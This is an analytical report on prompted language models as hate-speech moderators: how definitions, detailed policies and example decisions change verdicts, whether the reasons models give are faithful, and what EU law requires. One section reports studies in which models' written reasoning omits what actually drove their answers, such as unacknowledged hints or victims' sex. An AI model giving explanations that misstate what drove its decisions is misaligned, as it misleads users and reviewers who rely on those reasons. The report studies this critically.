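For HateDecide, Paschalides and colleagues tested the effect of a written definition by giving models the same posts with and without one. They ran CoPE and six set-ups of structured decision models on four datasets, for 28 comparisons. The shorter prompt contained only the task and the names of the two answers. The longer prompt added the dataset's own criteria and a description of each answer.

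Agreement with the labels improved significantly in 8 of the 28 comparisons and worsened significantly in 8, and the other 12 were inconclusive. Yet the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the decision models' verdicts. The table shows some of the cases, including two small Qwen models that answered through an interface called SemIf.

| | Verdicts changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
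|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, Dynamically Generated Hate | 19.1% | 7.9% | 11.2% | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Dynamically Generated Hate | 20.9% | 7.1% | 13.8% | −7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, HateXplain | 20.4% | 16.1% | 4.3% | +10.3 |
| CoPE, Dynamically Generated Hate | 9.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% | −2.3 |
| Jev, HateCheck | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% | +0.1 |

In the first row, almost one in five verdicts changed, but macro-F1 rose by less than a point. It rose although the definition made more verdicts wrong than it corrected, probably because the corrections were in the class where the model was weaker.

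The definition had a large effect on these models but often didn't bring their answers closer to the labels. In early experiments, the researchers also gave the models one generic definition for all four datasets. Nobody had labelled any of the datasets under it, so each dataset's own definition should have worked better. In the published figures, the generic definition did better in 14 of the 28 cases. The researchers ran no significance tests on this comparison, but it suggests that the definitions mostly changed how readily the models flagged posts in general, and did less to make them apply particular criteria.

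The experiment tested mostly small models and left out GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, so it is weak evidence about how the best current models use a definition.

### Definitions built from parts

Melis and colleagues studied which parts of a definition matter. They wrote a fixed phrase for each building block in their taxonomy and combined the phrases into 17 definitions for each model and dataset. The shortest mentioned only offensive language. Longer ones added details such as a list of group traits, the harm hate speech can do, implied hate, and exceptions. They tested three small models on 3,901 texts from each of three datasets and ran every prompt three times.

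| Macro-F1 | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HateCheck | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dynamically Generated Hate | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3 8B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.759 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B, HateCheck | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.817 |
| Mistral 7B, Dynamically Generated Hate | 0.561 | 0.538 | 0.622 |
| Mistral 7B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.791 | 0.771 | 0.782 |
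| Flan-T5, HateCheck | 0.722 | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| Flan-T5, Dynamically Generated Hate | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.642 |
| Flan-T5, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.755 |

The dataset's own definition lowered the score in five of the nine rows. Only Flan-T5 scored higher with it every time. The last column overstates performance because it shows the best of 17 results, picked after the fact. The researchers suspect that Llama 3 did so well on HateCheck without a definition because it had seen the texts in training.

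The wording of a definition affected scores as well as its content. The definition that comes with Measuring Hate Speech has the same elements as the researchers' basic definition of hate speech, but Llama 3 scored 3.5 points higher with it. Mistral scored slightly higher on all three datasets with the description of offensive language than with the basic definition. The basic definition differs only in requiring a link to a group trait, which should have improved the scores.

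Individual clauses had some of the intended effect. Adding a definition with a clause that excludes attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions from hate speech cut Mistral's error rate on HateCheck's misleading harmless cases from 35% to 23%, compared with no definition. But its error rate on hateful texts with disguised spellings rose from 21% to 29%, although the clause has nothing to do with spelling. The model apparently became more reluctant to flag anything.

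### One question for each criterion

If a model applies a long definition loosely, a platform could ask about each criterion separately and combine the answers with a fixed rule. Paschalides and colleagues tested this on ten models, this time including Sol and Luna. For Dynamically Generated Hate, the rule returned "hate" if the text was intentional and either supported a hateful entity or directed hostile conduct at a group the definition covers.

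On the three datasets other than HateCheck, splitting the question significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck, it lowered the score in 3 of 10 comparisons and never significantly improved it. Neither Sol nor Luna improved significantly on any dataset, and Luna's score fell 6.4 points on Measuring Hate Speech.

If a rule requires several answers of "yes", a single wrong "no" is enough to miss a hateful post. If a model recognises the target in 90% of hateful posts and the abuse in 90%, and the mistakes are independent, the rule catches only 81% of hateful posts. Decider's recall on HateCheck fell from 0.76 to 0.17. Laya missed many hateful texts in Dynamically Generated Hate because it answered that they weren't intentional.

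The gains came mostly from models that had flagged far too much. When asked directly, Qwen3.5-2B labeled nearly every comment in Measuring Hate Speech hateful. The separate questions removed 1,255 of its false alarms. In 96% of those, the model had labeled the comment abusive but found no attack on a group trait, so the group-trait criterion appears to have worked as intended.

Keeping the single question and only choosing a new threshold was simpler, though, and often worked as well as splitting the question. Across nine pairs of model and dataset, splitting did significantly better than the new threshold in one and worse in three.

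The better argument for asking about each criterion separately is that it leaves a record of the model's answers. A reviewer who sees that the model found abuse but no protected target knows what to check first. But the extra questions raised Jev's price by 64% to 139%. The answers may also be wrong, and nobody had labelled the individual criteria to check them against.

### Detailed rules on Bluesky posts

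Majumdar and colleagues got much more encouraging results on ModerationBench. They divided Bluesky's policy into short definitions of the labels (242 words), the principles behind them (1,574 words) and detailed rules about what each label covers and exempts (1,198 words). They then gave twelve models different combinations of these three parts and had them judge the posts.

With only the short definitions, the models flagged far more of the random posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. The principles helped less consistently, and for two models they increased flagging. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, F1 was high with the short definitions alone and hardly changed.

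These gains may not carry over to hate speech. Human moderators handle intolerance, rudeness and threats on Bluesky, which doesn't publish the rules they follow. The researchers therefore based most of the detailed rules on documentation from Hive, the company whose software helps Bluesky label images. Those rules cover topics such as nudity, gore and self-harm at length. For intolerance, the prompt had only a short note about telling hate speech apart from criticism, satire and political debate.

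Bluesky's policy is also short. The researchers counted 3,014 words, compared with 26,298 for Meta's, so the test doesn't show whether models can apply a policy as long as Meta's.

### Why rules helped in one test and not the other

The Bluesky rules mattered more than the definition of hate speech. Most models can already recognize hate speech reasonably well, so a one-paragraph definition may add little. Without the rules, they are less likely to draw the line between "sexual" and "porn" where Bluesky does, or to exclude swearing at a situation from the "rude" label.

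How much detailed rules appear to help also depends on the share of posts that are harmful. Suppose a model judges 1,000 random Bluesky posts, correctly flags 18 of the 27 violations and wrongly flags 42 other posts. If detailed rules halve the wrong flags, F1 rises from 0.41 to 0.55. In a test set where 69% of texts are hateful, as in HateCheck, halving the false alarm rate would raise macro-F1 by less than a point. Rules that mainly reduce wrong flags therefore look far more valuable on a live feed than on most hate speech datasets.

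The labels also fit the policy better in ModerationBench than in HateDecide. ModerationBench's annotators worked from Bluesky's definitions and wrote extra rules for difficult subjects such as artistic nudity and political criticism. The detailed rules in the prompt also cover these subjects. For HateDecide, the researchers paraphrased definitions from documents about datasets that other people had labelled years before, and the definition used for HateXplain did not come from HateXplain itself.

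Finally, the best performers on ModerationBench were large models that reasoned before answering, while the decision models in HateDecide answered directly. Nobody has run both experiments on the same models, so it is hard to know how much of the difference in results this explains. A platform whose rules differ from the everyday meaning of "hate speech", and whose model flags too much, has the best reason to expect detailed rules to help.

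### Past decisions as a guide

A platform can also show a model how it decided earlier cases. Bonagiri and colleagues found that this helped much more than explaining the rules. Their models judged YouTube videos from the titles, and half the test videos were harmful. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 69% with no examples to 78% with 14, and eight examples did just as well. Fuller definitions of the harms added at most 0.37 points.

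Some of that advantage may arise because the examples and the test videos were labelled by the same process. Examples can therefore reveal the labellers' habits, including ones missing from every definition. Learning these habits helps a model match the labels, but a platform might not want its model to copy habits that contradict its rules.

Majumdar and colleagues compared examples with rules more directly. Instead of the full policy, they gave models the short label definitions, ten past Bluesky decisions for each label and ten safe posts. The examples in this version were typical posts, those closest to the average for their label.

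| Random Bluesky posts | F1, full policy | F1, typical examples | Recall, full policy | Recall, typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

Gemini did almost equally well with the written policy and with examples. Gemma and Terra caught more violations with examples but also flagged more harmless posts. Other open models, such as Qwen 3.5, did worse with examples than with the policy.

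The examples also raised the cost, because every prompt contained dozens of posts, many with images. The bill for all 4,000 posts rose from about $41 to $113 for Gemini and from $63 to $2,001 for Terra, while F1 stayed the same.

Most models flagged far too many posts when their examples were the past cases most similar to each new post. On average, ten models wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless random posts with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with the most similar ones. Gemini was the exception and flagged fewer than 6% of posts with any of the three kinds of example.

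The choice of examples is probably the reason. For each new post, the search returned ten similar posts for every harm label but only ten safe ones, and the safe ones came from organisations such as news outlets and universities. An ordinary user's grumpy but harmless post would look much more like the harmful examples. Bonagiri and colleagues, whose models did well with similar examples, usually got better results when they let the search return unequal numbers of harmful and harmless titles. If seven of the eight most similar titles are harmful, the new one probably is too, but a fixed quota for each label removes that information.

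Using past decisions as examples also passes on their mistakes. The annotators judged that 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe, and the examples came from the same moderation service. On the posts Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma chose the same label with the full policy as with typical examples 82% of the time. It cleared 27 posts with the policy that it flagged with the examples, and the annotators agreed that 22 of them were safe.

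These tests compared rules and examples in separate prompts, so they don't show which the model would follow if a platform put both in the same prompt and they conflicted. That could happen after a rule change if the archive of examples still included decisions made under the old rule.

### Models trained to moderate

On ModerationBench, guard models were worse at following a policy than general-purpose models. Replacing Llama Guard 4's own list of harms with Bluesky's policy raised its F1 on the random posts only from 0.14 to 0.24, still well below its base model's 0.44. With the policy, Llama Guard wrongly flagged fewer of the verified organisations' posts (4%), but it still cleared many targeted insults that the policy defines as violations. Its training on a fixed list seems to have made it harder to adapt to a different policy.

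Mistral's Shieldstral is supposed to accept any policy, yet it scored only 0.13, while a general-purpose Mistral model scored 0.35. This comparison is less fair, because Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and the other model has 24 billion. Majumdar and colleagues also asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one for each harm, and flagged the post if any score passed 0.5. A model with an independent 4% chance of a false alarm on each question would flag about a third of harmless posts. Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts, so a higher threshold might have helped a lot.

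*CoPE* describes a training method for this problem. For some subjects, Zentropi wrote up to about 25 versions of a policy, from very permissive to very strict. One hate speech policy might ban subtle slights against many groups, while another might ban only violent threats against a few. The same post therefore appeared in training with opposite labels, and the model could get both right only by reading the policy.

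Zentropi then tested CoPE on posts and policy versions it had kept out of training. CoPE's F1 on hate speech was 0.91, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B. This test comes closer than an ordinary benchmark to measuring how well a model follows the written policy, because the right answer depends on the policy.

The conditions favoured CoPE, however. A tool based on GPT-4 produced most of the labels, and Zentropi's staff mainly checked the posts on which two wordings of a policy gave different results. They also kept rewriting each policy until the two wordings nearly always gave the same result, so the test policies were unusually clear and resembled the ones in training. On Ethos, an outside dataset, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 0.84, but Llama Guard 3 scored 0.83 using its fixed list of harms instead of the policy, so the Ethos scores are little evidence of whether a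 model follows a written policy.

In HateDecide, CoPE's agreement with the labels fell on all four datasets when it was given the definition, and the drop was significant on three. The definitions were single paragraphs, much vaguer than the policies CoPE was trained on. A platform that wants to use CoPE would probably need to write its rules in as much detail as those policies.

### Agreement with labels and obedience to rules

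A model that follows the definition can still disagree with the labels. For example, the definition for Measuring Hate Speech covers hostility based on "innate characteristics", and many people would say that religion isn't innate. If annotators labelled insults to a religious group as hateful, a model that applied the definition literally would be marked wrong on those posts.

Some evidence suggests that labels often don't match the written definitions. *DefVerify* (2024) examined models trained on six widely used hate speech datasets. For most of the datasets, the models failed to recognise things that the definition explicitly mentions. The labels may not have reflected the definition, or the models may not have learned it from them, but either way training on the labels didn't teach the written rule.

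Dragomir's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, tested two small models from 2024 on HateCheck with seven different definitions of hate speech. Llama 3 8B's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but the share of harmless texts it flagged ranged from 32% to 47%. One definition excluded statements that criticise hateful content. With that definition, Llama still misjudged 78% of the texts that quote hate to condemn it, down from 97% with the most basic definition. These texts are not hateful by either the definition or HateCheck's labels, so the model failed to follow the definition.

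Another definition came from Croatian criminal law and covered only public incitement to violence or hatred. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 63% of texts under it, its lowest rate for any definition, while Llama flagged 82%, its highest, so at least one of the models must have misapplied it often.

Newer models do much better on HateCheck. GPT-6 Sol's score is nearly perfect, so it must classify most of the counterspeech correctly. But Sol has probably learned to classify counterspeech as non-hateful, as HateCheck does, so the score doesn't show that it would follow a rule that conflicts with what it has learned.

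Researchers could measure directly whether a model obeys a written policy by giving it two versions that differ in a single clause, and including posts whose correct verdict depends on that clause. One version could protect veterans, as YouTube's policy does, and the other could leave them out, as Meta's does. People would first record whom each post targets, what it says about them, and whether the writer endorses it. Those facts would determine the correct verdict under each version. Paschalides and colleagues recommend something similar, with several definitions for the same texts and labels for each criterion.

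| Invented results | Flagged when the policy protects veterans | Flagged when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100 insults to veterans | 92 | 40 |
| 100 insults to a religious group | 95 | 94 |
| 100 harmless posts about veterans | 3 | 2 |

The clause influences this model's answers, but 40 of 100 still contradict it. If insults to veterans made up 1% of an ordinary benchmark, these errors would lower accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the problem would be easy to miss.

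The researchers should also run each policy twice, along with a reworded copy that shouldn't change the decisions. Some clauses should contradict what models have probably learned, for instance by making stamp collectors a protected group. Meta's old and new rules on comparing women to household objects would be a realistic case. Adding examples decided under the old rules to the new policy would show whether models follow the policy or the examples.

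A platform could run a small version of this test before every rule change. Judging 300 posts under two short policies would cost less than a dollar at GPT-6 Sol's price on HateCheck, so most of the expense would be the moderators' time choosing and labelling the posts.

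## Whether the reasons a model gives explain its decision

Testing a model on two versions of a policy shows whether its verdicts follow the rules. A platform can also ask the model to write a reason for each verdict, but that reason may not describe how the model decided, though users and reviewers may read it that way.

### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing, without being faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the decision. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily this can happen. The researchers prompted GPT-3 to explain why a tweet was hateful and, separately, why the same tweet was not hateful. One user had tweeted a suggestion to ban the Nazis before worrying about the user's own tweets. GPT-3 wrote that this was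 hateful because it played down Nazi ideology, and also that it was harmless because it only made a suggestion about whom to ban. The researchers had supplied the verdict both times, so GPT-3 had made no decision for either explanation to describe.

A model might remove the post "Norlanders are too damn lazy to mow their lawns" and explain that it insults people for their nationality. Nobody can look up the model's true reasons, so researchers usually test such an explanation by changing the input and checking whether the decision changes.

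| Change to the post | If the explanation is faithful | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| "Norlanders" becomes "My neighbours" | The model allows the post and stops mentioning nationality | The model still removes the post |
| "damn" disappears | The model removes the post for the same reason | The model allows the post, although its explanation never mentioned swearing |

The tester has to run each version of the post several times, because a borderline verdict can change by chance. The edit also must not change whether the post breaks the rules. Even a faithful explanation can describe a bad decision. For example, "I removed this because it contains the word 'damn'" might accurately explain the decision of a model that is enforcing the wrong rule.

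### Evidence from recent models

In one common test, researchers put a hint about the answer into a question and, if the model changes its answer to match, check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint as little as 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 open models were less likely to mention in their reasoning that they were following a user's preference when they had to infer it than when the prompt stated it. A model also has to infer a writer's dialect, so its reasoning might well leave dialect out.

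Newer models fall for hints less often, which makes these tests less informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tried a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five predictor models then guessed each model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

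$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried information about how they decide. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also reports positive results from a similar test that included human users.

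But most of that information didn't depend on the model having special knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only about two to four points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Explanations may help mainly because models judge cases in similar ways, so one model's good argument for an answer is a fair guide to how other models judge.

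In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation also led all five predictors to the wrong guess. GPT-5.2, for example, was given a choice between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, and its explanation was that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the four men. Its first explanation had not mentioned the victims' sex, even though swapping the men and women changed its choice.

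The explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. None of the seven datasets involved moderation. Deciding whether a joke about a nationality is hateful seems closer to a moral dilemma than to a diagnosis, so the average for all seven may overstate how useful explanations would be for hate speech.

### Swearing as a hidden cause

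*Profanity as a cue* (March 2026) comes closer to testing moderation. Ye, Song and colleagues changed the swearing in a text and checked whether the verdict on hate speech changed too. The main test used HateCheck and four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Qwen 3, and Gemma 3 12B), along with Llama Guard 3 and Perspective API.

| Text | Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with swearing | Hide the swear word | Rose sharply, often to nearly perfect |
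| Harmless, no swearing | Add a swear word at the end | Fell a lot |
| Hateful, with swearing | Hide the swear word | Fell for every system |
| Hateful, no swearing | Add a swear word at the end | Hardly changed for the language models |

The results for harmless texts are the most convincing. Adding "Damn." to "Refugees talk about life under occupation" doesn't make it an attack on refugees, yet changes like this often led models to label the text hateful. The larger models made this mistake more often than the smaller ones. Llama Guard 3 made it less often than the general-purpose models, so training for moderation seems to have helped.

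The drop for hateful texts is harder to interpret because this group apparently included texts with slurs, and hiding a slur can remove the attack. Accuracy fell much less when the researchers replaced the word with a tag indicating profanity.

When swearing was added, asking the models to reason for two or three sentences before answering helped the larger models but often made the smaller ones worse. The prompt told the models to start by checking for profanity, which may have drawn attention to the words they needed to ignore.

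Ye and colleagues tested only the models' verdicts, but a platform could easily ask for reasons too. If a model flags the refugee text only when it ends in "Damn." and explains that the text demeans refugees, the explanation is wrong about what changed the verdict. The newest models do much better on HateCheck than the ones Ye and colleagues tested, but they may still have a milder version of the problem, since GPT-6 Sol often mistook merely offensive posts for hateful ones.

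### Reasons for verdicts on reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test because the same word can be an insult or a sign of friendship. *Policy Over Purpose*, by Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang, uses 100 posts for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and in about 59% of posts the majority considered the slur reclaimed.

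The audit covers nine systems: Perspective API, four moderation systems such as omni-moderation and WildGuard, and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat). Most date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

Cohen's kappa between the systems and the community members ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was highest for the slur against women. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and omni-moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions.

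However, the basic prompt put the models at a disadvantage because it left out something the community members had to assume, that the writer belonged to the group. The longer prompt included this and also defined reclaimed and derogatory use. Nearly half of the posts came from the deliberately difficult Dynamically Generated Hate dataset, so ordinary posts might be easier.

Five of the systems also gave written reasons. Chance and Chang compared these using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. The average score between different models was about 0.91, and Chance and Chang conclude that models explain their verdicts in much the same way even when those verdicts differ.

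That figure is less striking than it looks, because BERTScore tends to be high for any two English sentences on the same subject and can stay high even when a "not" reverses the meaning. The average also includes posts on which the models agreed. Still, the figure suggests that a reader couldn't tell a good verdict from a bad one by the style of the reason.

The definitions in the longer prompt had a clearer effect. Words from the definition of reclaimed use, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became prominent in the reasons. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the two most characteristic words in the reasons for *derogatory* verdicts on all three slurs. Chance and Chang take this as a sign that the models restated the definitions whatever their verdict.

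A model that repeats a definition's words may be applying it carefully. A careful person would also use those words whether or not a post fits the definition, as in "this is not reclamatory, because it expresses no pride". The verdicts are better evidence of how well a model applies the policy. With the definitions, most of the verdicts that Gemma 2 changed became correct, while most of those that Llama 3.1 and WildChat changed became wrong. If reasons written in the policy's language can accompany either result, that language doesn't show that a model has applied the policy well.

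The definitions also made the models' reasons less specific. Without them, the models cited affection and playfulness as reasons for calling the slur against women reclaimed, and several cited emojis or hashtags. The reasons for all three slurs converged on identity, camaraderie and pride when the definitions were included. A user would probably find "the laughing emojis suggest a joke between friends" easier to confirm or dispute than "the post expresses camaraderie."

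As part of their explanations, the models had to choose which of eight contexts the slur appeared in, such as a quotation, sarcasm or counterspeech. This part had a right answer, and the models usually got it wrong, which would have misled a moderator who relied on them. Without definitions, the five models matched the community members on 23% to 35% of posts. Definitions raised the best result to 41%, but WildChat's fell from 28% to 5%.

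### The rules that models cite

A reason that quotes the policy is easier to check than one that paraphrases it. For ModerationBench, Majumdar and colleagues asked models to justify their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and to quote the policy passages that supported each verdict. The policy contained 177 rules, and Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each left about half of them uncited.

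When the two models gave the same verdict, they cited much the same rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their citation frequencies. When their verdicts differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it fell from 0.87 to 0.48.

One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma labelled it a threat, citing the policy's rule against promoting violence, while Qwen called it safe, citing the policy's passage that allows provocative political commentary. A person could defend either verdict.

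The two researchers who reviewed the disagreements between Gemma and Qwen had similarly low agreement on which model had found stronger support in the policy (a kappa of 0.25) and on which verdict was better (0.27). When one model chose "rude" and the other "safe", the researchers agreed on the better support in 60% of cases but on the better verdict in only 40%, so agreeing on which model cited the policy better did not always mean agreeing on which was right.

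This analysis doesn't show that the cited rules caused the verdicts. The researchers asked for the reasons in a later message, after the model had answered, and told it not to describe its reasoning or the alternatives it had considered. A model that has just answered "threat" will naturally cite the rule about threats, so different verdicts would lead to different citations even if the rules had played no part in the decision.

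A platform could test whether a cited rule influenced the decision by deleting the rule and running the post again. If Qwen labeled the Nazi post safe because of the passage on political commentary, removing that passage should make a violation verdict more likely, while removing an unrelated rule should change nothing. Software can also check that each quotation appears in the policy, which would stop users from receiving invented rules but doesn't test whether the quoted rule influenced the decision.

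### How reasons affect the people who read them

An unfaithful reason can do harm by persuading people. Wang and colleagues recruited 2,400 people online to rate 100 tweets for hatefulness from 1 to 5. Some saw only the tweet, and others also saw GPT-3's argument for one verdict or its arguments for both.

| Average rating | No explanation | Case for hateful | Case for not hateful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
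| Tweets labelled not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Tweets labelled hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

A one-sided explanation moved the ratings of harmless tweets by almost half a point in either direction. An argument that a tweet was harmless also lowered the ratings of hateful ones. Showing both arguments left the averages almost unchanged.

The paper also reports that explanations led people to misjudge about 20% of the tweets, but this probably overstates the effect. A tweet counted as misjudged if the majority of three readers who saw an explanation differed from the majority of three others who didn't. The original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets, so some of those majorities would have differed even without explanations. The readers also weren't trained moderators. GPT-3 is very old, and a current model would presumably write more persuasive arguments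 for both right and wrong verdicts.

Explanations that give both sides take longer to read. The most detailed ones averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them didn't scroll to the end before rating the tweet. A moderator with 20 seconds per post might not finish them either. A platform could instead have moderators record a first judgment before seeing the model's reason, at least on a sample of posts, and measure how often they change it after reading the reason.

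*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves et al., 2024) tested explanations on real moderators. Generic explanations made no difference to their speed, and the moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations cut decision time by 7.4%. If a moderator spends 20 seconds on each post, that saves about 1.5 seconds per post, or roughly 400 hours per million posts. This would be useful to a large platform, though the faster decisions wouldn't necessarily be better.

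Kath and colleagues suggest that models could help reviewers by highlighting the relevant clauses of a long policy. This use depends less on faithfulness, because the reviewer can read the clause and the post and decide whether it applies. The highlighting can still mislead the reviewer if it includes a prohibition but leaves out the exemption.

### People also find their reasons afterwards

Defenders of prompted moderation can fairly reply that the reasons human moderators give may not explain their decisions either. A moderator may react to a post in seconds and work out why only when someone asks. She may sincerely believe that she removed it for insulting a nationality when in fact the swearing put her off. Appeal bodies normally check only whether the stated reason supports the decision.

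This reply shows that a model's reasons don't have to be perfectly faithful before anyone may use them. Models and moderators still differ, though, because a model's hidden bias against a dialect would affect far more posts than one moderator's would.

People can also stand by a reason or give it up, whereas a model can keep giving new ones. A user who rebuts one reason shouldn't have to answer another each time. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LMs* (2025) describes a model that gave its reasons for calling a text toxic and then confirmed that it needed no others. When asked what information from outside the text might be needed, the model gave more reasons anyway, including a new accusation of victim blaming.

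On the other hand, models are much easier to test than human moderators. A platform can run 50 versions of the same post through a model in minutes, each with a different word changed, whereas a moderator would remember the earlier versions. The platform therefore has less excuse for not knowing what drives the model's decisions.

### What a reason must do on appeal

A reason can be useful on appeal even if it isn't a causal account, as long as it gives the user something definite to answer. Suppose a platform removes "My uncle calls Norlanders lazy. He has never met one." A notice that the post "contains hateful content" gives the writer nothing to work with. A better reason would have four parts:

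- the words at issue, "Norlanders lazy";
- the rule, which forbids insults to people's character based on their nationality;
- the facts the verdict depends on, here that the writer agrees with the uncle;
- why no exemption applies, in this case because the post doesn't condemn the insult.

The writer can now reply that the second sentence mocks the uncle, and a reviewer can see at once that she is right. The stated reason is wrong and nothing else supports the removal, whether the model misread that sentence or just reacted to the words "Norlanders" and "lazy". A record of the model's separate answers on target, abuse and stance would help the reviewer find the mistake, even if those answers didn't cause the verdict.

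For this to work, the platform has to treat the reason as binding. If the reviewer rejects it, the platform should restore the post unless a person finds a different violation, in which case the writer should get a new notice and another chance to respond. Otherwise the reason has no effect on the outcome, whatever the law requires the notice to contain. The reviewer should also judge the post afresh, not just whether the model's argument sounds convincing, since Wang and colleagues' readers found arguments for both sides persuasive.

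If a writer suspects that the model penalises her dialect, even a binding reason can't settle the question. To find out, the platform would have to rewrite her post in standard English, run both versions several times and compare the verdicts. One post would prove little, so it should repeat the test on a few hundred posts in that dialect and have speakers of the dialect check that the rewrites keep the original meaning.

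## What users and regulators are owed, and what a prompted model can supply

The law partly determines whether a platform has to test its model for bias against a dialect, or stand by the reasons it gives. The EU's rules are particularly detailed. Its Digital Services Act covers moderation directly, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its privacy law, gives people rights over automated decisions. Legislators wrote both before platforms began to moderate with prompted models, so lawyers have to work out how the duties apply.

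### Duties under the Digital Services Act

Four articles matter most here, in the text from the Council of the European Union.

| | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | All online intermediaries | Publish clear terms, including how software and people moderate; enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately |
| Article 15 | The same, except micro and small firms | Report on moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |
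| Article 17 | All services that host users' content | Give a clear and specific statement of reasons for each restriction |
| Article 20 | Online platforms, except micro and small firms | Run a free complaints system that doesn't decide solely by automated means |

Article 14 is a problem for policy-as-prompt because a policy that works well for a model can be too long for users to read. The article doesn't clearly oblige a platform to publish its prompt. But it does require the public terms to describe any restrictions on what users may post, so a platform can't add a ban to the prompt and leave it out of the terms. The platform must also tell users about significant changes to the terms, even though an engineer can change a rule in the prompt in minutes.

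The Act also requires platforms to handle complaints, and reports of illegal content, in a "non-arbitrary" manner, but it doesn't define the term. A platform could argue that a fixed model applying published rules isn't arbitrary. A user could reply that an equally accurate prompt would have left her post up. The text of the Act doesn't settle which is right.

Article 15 doesn't specify how to measure accuracy, though it lets the Commission set reporting templates. The choice of measure matters a lot. On the random Bluesky posts described earlier, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Bluesky's own system were both about 97.6% accurate, even though Gemini caught far more of the violations. A useful report would give precision and recall for each type of violation and each language.

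### When a platform owes reasons and an appeal

A platform must give the user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, stops payments for it, or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. It must do so by the day the restriction starts. No statement is required for deceptive high-volume commercial content, when the platform doesn't have the user's contact details, or when the authorities ordered the restriction.

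Husovec (2024) points out in *Fair Moderation Process* that Article 17 does not stop an automated system from issuing the statement. He expects larger platforms to automate it more. He also thinks the article's scope will cause disputes. He would require individual explanations when a platform loads a blacklist of specific items into its ranking system, but only public disclosure when it changes the system to rank violent content lower in general.

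Using a prompted model to score every post for hate and demote some of them resembles both an individual decision and a general change to the feed, because each post gets its own score but the scoring applies to everyone. Article 17 lists demotion as a restriction, which favours explaining each decision individually. If courts instead treated the scoring as a general change, a platform could demote thousands of borderline posts without explaining any of those decisions to their writers.

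Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, including people who reported a post that the platform left up. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, but the article doesn't explicitly require a person to decide each one. A model could draft every answer for a supervisor to approve. Approving hundreds of drafts without opening the posts would probably not meet the requirement, but the text doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

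Users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and its decision doesn't bind the platform. Users pay little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees, which gives the platform a financial reason to correct obvious mistakes earlier.

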